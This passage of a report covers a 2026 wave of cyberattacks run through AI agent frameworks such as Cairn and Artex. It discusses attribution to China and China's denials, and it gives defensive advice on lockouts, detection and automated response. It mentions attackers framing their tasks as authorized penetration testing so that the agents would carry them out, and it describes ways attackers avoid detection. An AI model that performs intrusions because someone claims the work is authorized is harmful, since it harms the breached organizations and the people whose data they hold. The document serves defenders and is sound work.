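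But spies also collect personal data in bulk. In 2020 US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with breaking into Equifax, a credit agency that held data on about 145 million Americans. An intelligence service can combine such records with others to identify or approach particular people. A teachers' union is also a political organization, so the attackers could have been more interested in its contacts than in its ordinary members.

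Alternatively, the operator may have been spying on most of the targets and attacked the union for money. Unit 42 has a tag, MIX, for combined state and criminal motives, but did not use it here. The attack on the union could also have been a test of the software, in which case the choice of target would reveal little about the attackers' aims.

How the attackers used the records would be better evidence of who they were than their choice of victim. Trying to sell the records would suggest crime, while searching them for particular names would suggest spying. EconoTimes mentions no sale or ransom demand, but stolen data can go on sale months later.

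### Who could have been directing the attackers

Proof that the attackers were spies would not show whom they were working for. Government officers, contractors and freelancers hoping to sell what they found could all have attacked the same organizations with the same tools, and the four clues do not distinguish between them.

Governments sometimes make much more specific accusations. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), published in October by ten agencies from seven countries, identified a company, Integrity Technology Group, that had enabled the hackers behind other attacks. Government agencies may be able to use intercepted messages or court orders to trace who paid or instructed a hacker, while a security company usually has to work from the attackers' software, servers and victims.

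### Amazon's evidence and possible links

Amazon's evidence about the attacker who targeted universities was much like Unit 42's. Greig reported that the operator wrote instructions in Simplified Chinese and had set the timestamps to China Standard Time. Simplified characters fit mainland China better than Taiwan or Hong Kong, which mostly use traditional ones, but people in Singapore and Malaysia also write in Simplified Chinese. The time setting is easy to change. Greig gives no confidence level for the connection with China.

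A regular working day is harder to fake than a clock setting, because attackers have to keep to it for weeks or months. Unit 42 used this kind of evidence for CL-STA-1087, a group that had targeted Southeast Asian militaries, according to VPNCentral's *China-linked hackers quietly targeted Southeast Asian military systems for years, researchers say*. The group was active during working hours in China's time zone and used China-based cloud services and some Simplified Chinese. Unit 42 concluded, again with moderate confidence, that the group operated from China.

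Working hours are less useful as evidence when AI agents carry out the attacks, because the agents can continue through the night. Investigators would have to look at when a person started each project or typed a hint, and in the Cairn campaign that might leave them with little more than 25 starting times.

Greig does not connect the university attacks with CL-STA-1238. The attackers in both cases used Cairn and wrote Chinese, and Amazon found the university attacker's server on 10 September, within the period that Unit 42 covered. These similarities are weak evidence of a link, because NorForge's criminals also used Cairn and wrote Chinese that autumn. The attackers' habits also differed a little. The university attacker left a panel open and supplied server addresses, while the attackers Unit 42 investigated had a login page and often supplied domain names. One person could have worked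 both ways at different times.

The "AIScan Runner Skills" pack would be a better test of whether two attacks are linked, because the public version of Cairn does not include it. Finding it on another attacker's server would suggest a shared operator or supplier, but it would not prove that the operators were the same, since attackers can share or sell such add-ons.

Use of the same tool is also weak evidence of motive. According to Greig, attackers had used Artex against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, and Microsoft said that Chinese state-backed attackers had used it against ConnectWise, an IT management company. Google's report of Cairn attacks on American aerospace companies therefore does not show that the same group was responsible, even though aerospace would fit CL-STA-1238's targets.

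The login page in Unit 42's case is weak evidence of a government attacker. It fits Snorre's assumption that government attackers would secure their panels, but Snorre also found other protected Cairn panels.

### Responses from China and outside experts

The Chinese foreign ministry had rejected similar accusations before Unit 42 published its report. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers used. Spokesperson Lin Jian replied that the American statement "lacks factual evidence" and called the United States the world's biggest hacking empire, according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). Lin also said China opposed hacking and took legal action against it.

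Eight days before the Cairn report, spokesperson Mao Ning responded to a British warning that China was "highly likely" to be using AI routinely in hacking by 2028. According to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026), Mao called the accusation speculative and said Britain was using it as a pretext to curb China's AI development. Mao also called for new rules at the United Nations. A forecast can fairly be called speculative, but the word would fit Unit 42's report less well, because that report describes attacks that had already happened. General denials are also weak evidence about any particular case, since a government would probably issue them whether or not it was responsible.

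EconoTimes quotes no outside expert on Unit 42's attribution. Anthropic attributed its 2025 case with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese government, but Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that independent agencies had not yet confirmed this. It quoted a commentator who praised Anthropic's openness but asked how the company had identified the attackers and which organizations they had targeted. Unit 42 has given its reasons in the Cairn case, so outsiders can debate them, but to test the most important one, the choice of targets, they would need to know who the targets were.

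## What defenders are advised to do

According to EconoTimes, Unit 42 recommended strengthening identity controls, exposing fewer systems to the internet, and patching software. It recommended these steps because the attackers had used basic gaps, such as default passwords and ways around login checks, which defenders knew how to close long before anyone attacked with AI agents. Mirko Zorz reported Unit 42's view that these measures "still work".

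Identity controls determine who can log in and what each account may do. The best known is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a guessed password is not enough to log in. Exposed systems are those an outsider can reach, including login pages, databases and forgotten test servers. Taking some of them offline leaves an agent fewer systems to attack. Patching means installing the fixes that software makers release.

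An organization can follow all of this advice without knowing who the attacker is, whether CL-STA-1238 was spying for a government, or whether a person or an AI agent is guessing its passwords.

### Measures for each weakness

Neither press account matches Unit 42's recommendations to particular weaknesses. The measures below are ordinary security practice.

| Weakness in the campaign | Measure | What the measure leaves open |
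|---|---|---|
| Guessed or default passwords | Multi-factor authentication, a ban on common passwords, new passwords for new equipment | Theft of a session after the user has logged in |
| Shared VPN passwords | A separate credential and a second factor for each person | Theft of one person's credential and second factor |
| Storage open to writing | No changes without a login, and saved copies of earlier versions | Changes by someone using a stolen account |
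| Faulty account creation | Corrected code, and tests that nobody gets a session before proving who they are | Flaws the testers did not think to look for |
| Open registration | Approval of new accounts, and no display of other users' details | Applicants who lie convincingly |
| Exposed cloud interfaces | Access only from known networks or accounts | Attackers who are already inside |
| Old unpatched flaws | A list of all software in use, and prompt installation of fixes | Flaws that have no fix yet |

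Installing software makers' patches fully addresses only the last row. The union's faulty account creation needed a code fix, which the union would have had to make itself if the system was custom-built. The same goes for the flaws that let one user see another's records or gain an administrator's powers. The remaining weaknesses come from settings and habits. An organization that had installed every available update could still have been open to most of what the attackers tried, although the press accounts do not give how often they used each weakness.

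Sharing VPN passwords is a bad habit. Organizations put off changing a shared password because they have to tell everyone who uses it, and login records cannot show which person used it. The operator had shared passwords for several of the semiconductor equipment supplier's sites, but it is unclear whether the agents got in with them.

Drew Todd, a writer for the security events company SecureWorld, would put identity controls first. In *FBI ARTEX Alert*, he described AI-driven attackers as "logging in, not breaking in", often by using trust that organizations had already granted. That description fits two of the four breaches known in any detail, at the standards body and the semiconductor company, where the agents guessed passwords. Multi-factor authentication would probably have blocked those guesses at the standards body. It might not have helped at the semiconductor company if the password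 belonged to a program, since a program can't read a code from a phone. It would not have helped at the union, where the attackers did not have to prove an identity.

### What a limit on failed logins would do

Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. Amazon's figures from the university case show how much such a limit can achieve. The agents made their more than 30,000 guesses on about 80 user names over more than six hours. Zeljka Zorz reported that they spread the guesses over five systems: a remote-login service, an administrators' dashboard, network storage, a VPN server and the campus portal.

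The 30,000 guesses came at about 83 a minute over 360 minutes, an average of 375 for each of the 80 usernames. If the university had locked each username after 10 failures, counted across all five systems, the systems would have checked only 800 guesses and rejected the other 97 percent without checking the password.

This result assumes that the lock lasts for the rest of the attack, that all five systems share one count, and that the agents keep the same pace and spread their guesses evenly over the names and systems. The next table shows what happens if the systems don't share one count.

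| Rule | Guesses checked | Share of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30,000 | 100% |
| 10 failures across all systems, 15-minute lock | 12,000 | 40% |
| 10 failures across all systems, one-hour lock | 4,800 | 16% |
| 10 failures on each system separately, lasting lock | 4,000 | 13% |
| 10 failures across all systems, lasting lock | 800 | 3% |

A short lock is much weaker because an agent can try again every 15 minutes all night, while a person might give up after the third lockout.

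Limiting agents to 10 password guesses reduces the risk of a break-in by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of guesses. Agents that know the limit can try the most likely passwords first, and one of those may be right. The limit would not have prevented any break-in at this university, because all 30,000 guesses failed.

Locking accounts harms the people whose names the agents use. At 83 guesses a minute, all 80 would be locked out within 10 minutes, and each would need help from the university's IT staff. Many universities publish their staff's names, so someone who only wanted to cause trouble could do the same. A gentler rule would delay each new attempt longer than the last, or require a second factor after several failures, so that the real user can still get in.

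A limit for each name also does little against password spraying, the method that worked at the standards body. An attacker with 5,000 names could try three common passwords on each, for a total of 15,000 guesses, without reaching a limit of 10 on any of them. An organization has to count failures across all its accounts to catch this. Banning the most common passwords also helps, since sprayers try those.

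### Recognizing an agent at work

Speed is one sign of an automated attack. In *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, Elastic, a search and security software company, described an intrusion into Amazon's cloud platform by attackers using CyberStrikeAI. The numbers in the title come from the platform's activity records and work out to about 400 requests a second, far faster than anyone could type.

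Speed like this proves that a program sent the requests, but not that a language model was involved. Ordinary scripts are just as fast, and companies run thousands of them for backups and maintenance. Models usually take longer than a few milliseconds to choose an action, so the burst probably came from a script that an agent or a person started.

The intrusion involved eight identities in four cloud accounts and lasted 16 days. Nobody could have reacted during the burst, but a defender who noticed it within a day or so might have prevented much of what followed. Elastic built two detection rules from the case.

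The password guessing at the university was nearly 300 times slower than Elastic's burst. If the guesses were spread evenly over five systems, each would have recorded about 17 failed logins a minute, which a large campus might not notice. An alarm set for hundreds of requests a second would not have gone off. Organizations therefore need to watch for both sudden bursts and moderate activity that goes on for hours without a pause.

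Unusual software is a less reliable sign. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of Unit 42 reported on several other campaigns in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, published on 24 November. They found that attackers' agents used standard tools but left "distinct operational traces". Administrators use many of the same tools, so defenders have to look at how somebody is using a tool as well as which tool it is.

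The FBI described some of these patterns on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which listed faster decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered credentials. The FBI uses "super intelligence" for all artificial intelligence because of an executive order from the Trump administration, as Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The title therefore does not mean that the attackers' AI was smarter than people.

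These patterns should apply to Cairn too, because its agents read the result of each action before choosing the next. The FBI's more specific clues apply only to Artex, the tool behind many of the attacks the FBI covered. They include the word "artex" in file names and in the labels that programs send to identify themselves. Artex and Cairn are separate tools, although the Artex documentation cited Cairn as a design reference, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The name will become less useful even for detecting Artex. The security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples of the software into 11 families of modified copies, some of which had new names.

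Defenders can also search for labels that agents leave in their work. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), who work for the cloud security company Wiz, reported in *Agentic Attacks* that agents put words such as "pentest" and "recon" into account names and other places victims could see, often with a task number that went up by one each time. The labels may be a side effect of telling a model that it is doing authorized testing, as the Cairn attackers did. Searching for them is easy for now, but an operator could probably remove them with one more instruction. Defenders also shouldn't treat such a label as proof that somebody approved the work, since the FBI warned that attackers' traffic may contain words such as "authorized".

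Blocking the attackers' internet addresses is of limited use. The FBI published 102 addresses with its December warning, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). In one campaign that Wiz followed, the attacker used more than 220 addresses against a single target, with a new one for almost every request. Many belonged to home internet connections that the attacker had rented through a commercial service, so blocking them could shut out real customers. McCarthy and Ramati concluded that blocking and sharing addresses "do very little" against such attackers. The FBI advised organizations to investigate an address before blocking it, because cloud companies reassign addresses.

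Wiz calls these attacks "noisy", but AI-run attacks in general may not be, because an agent that worked slowly and without labels would be less likely to appear in such reports.

### Automating the first response

Detecting an attack helps only if someone responds in time. On 13 November, the FBI warned in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access, meaning control of an account with an administrator's powers, in under three hours. If a company's security staff leave at six in the evening and return at eight in the morning, an attacker who starts as they leave could have that access by nine, eleven hours before anyone reads the first alert.

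The three-hour figure comes from Microsoft, as YAC News pointed out, and describes the faster attacks. NorForge found that successful Cairn projects in its largest criminal group took almost 23 hours on average, which would leave many companies time to respond. But an organization can't know in advance whether an attack will be fast or slow.

Amazon's CJ Moses made the same point about the zero-day at the university, warning that an agent that finds and exploits a flaw in minutes is done "faster than many security operations centers can manually triage an alert", as Greig reported. Triage is the first look at an alert to decide whether it matters. Amazon for this reason urged companies to automate their security response, according to TECH+'s Japanese news report *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026).

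The FBI's December advice combines automatic containment with human approval of payments, Constantin reported. Containment means limiting what an attacker can reach, for instance by suspending an account or disconnecting a machine. This makes sense because a person can restore a suspended account in minutes, but a company may never recover money sent to a thief. By the same reasoning, a person would also decide whether to erase a machine or shut down a production line.

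At the semiconductor company, a simple rule could have suspended every new administrator account until a second employee confirmed it. The rule would also have to cover new tokens, and it would occasionally delay a real administrator for an hour.

Automatic containment disrupts legitimate work when the alarm is wrong. If a company's own programs produce 2,000 bursts of activity a day and a detection rule mistakes one in a thousand for an attack, the company would disconnect its own programs twice a day. An attacker who worked out the rule could also trigger it deliberately, as with the login limit. Organizations can reduce both problems by automating only the mildest useful action, such as asking the user to log in again, and leaving harsher steps to staff.

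### Advice and advertising

Wiz and Google, like Palo Alto Networks, sell products as well as giving advice. Wiz refers its customers to its own detection product. Google's security researchers and its Mandiant consultants published their guidance, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), on 30 October. The page it appears on invites readers to contact Mandiant.

Security companies' advice is easier to trust if it would still make sense with a competitor's product, or with none. Unit 42's three recommendations pass this test, since an organization can change default passwords and switch off unused servers without buying anything. Automated detection and response is harder to judge because few organizations can build it themselves, and companies that recommend it, including Palo Alto Networks, also sell it. Still, the argument that defenders need automation to respond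 quickly enough is sound, and cloud services often include basic versions of these tools.

McCarthy and Ramati wrote that the rules used to catch one campaign did not depend on whether the attacker was using an AI framework. This is a reason to be skeptical of new products sold specifically to stop AI attacks.

Agreement between these sources is also weaker evidence than it seems. Wiz is part of Google, and its researchers worked with Google's on the same subject. The FBI doesn't sell security products, but YAC News found that most of the case details in its November alert came from companies. Details can also change as sources pass them on. The FBI wrote that a compromise of the IT company ConnectWise had enabled access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, whereas YAC News described attempted sign-ins at that many accounts. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has more direct experience.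 Skinner reported that CISA said in early December it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but it is unclear from that word how many there were.

An organization could also test itself with the free tools that attackers use, but running them can be dangerous. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warned in November about a ready-made package of Artex with a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. People had downloaded the package about 9,000 times, according to YAC News, although nobody had publicly reported an attack through the backdoor.

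### Whether basic measures are enough

Palo Alto Networks has sent mixed messages about this. In August, its Unit 42 team said that the advantage had moved from defenders to attackers and that organizations were unprepared (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). In November, Unit 42 said that basic measures still worked. Three weeks later, the company's researchers warned that security teams would have to make structural changes to handle the workload (Jones, 2026, *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*).

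These statements are compatible if the measures work as well as ever but organizations have to apply them more thoroughly. If a company has 200 systems on the internet and one still has its default password, an attacker with time to check 20 at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it. Agents that check all 200 will find it. Changing the password stops both attackers, but securing 199 of the 200 systems used to be fairly safe and no longer is. The extra work is finding the last system, and a company with fewer exposed systems has fewer to check.

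The zero-day in MONAI Label is the clearest example of a flaw that defenders could not have patched in time, but Unit 42's other recommendations would still have helped. A university that had put the program behind a VPN with multi-factor authentication would probably have kept the agents out, even without knowing about the flaw. Giving the program fewer permissions on the server could also have limited the damage.

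KBY Technologies argued in *Amazon* that defenders could learn more from the agents' failures at the universities than from the zero-day, and that the case did not prove defenders were "suddenly outmatched". The failures support the case for ordinary defenses, but some of the targets that held out were not well protected. One was the database that required no login, and KBY Technologies rightly considered the agents' failure there no reason to leave such a database open. Better agents, or the same ones on another day, might have succeeded.

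Finding people to do the work is the harder problem. Four of the organizations that Unit 42 identified as targets worked in human rights or civil society. Such groups can hold information that puts people in danger, yet small ones may have no security staff. Google estimates that its guidance takes 35 minutes to read, and carrying it out would presumably take far longer. Outside help may also be slow to arrive. McCarthy and Ramati wrote that requests to Wiz's incident responders had tripled and that demand across the industry was overwhelming.

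A small group can still start with the steps that take little time or money. Turning on multi-factor authentication for email and file storage takes an afternoon, and deleting an old website is free. If the group moved from its own server to a large hosting company's service, full-time staff there would do most of the patching, but the group would have to trust the company with its data and still choose safe settings. Most small groups can't watch for attacks at night unless a hosting company or a donor provides that service. A group that bought its membership system from a supplier also couldn't fix a flaw like the one at the teachers' union itself. It would have to wait for the supplier to fix it, or take the system offline in the meantime.
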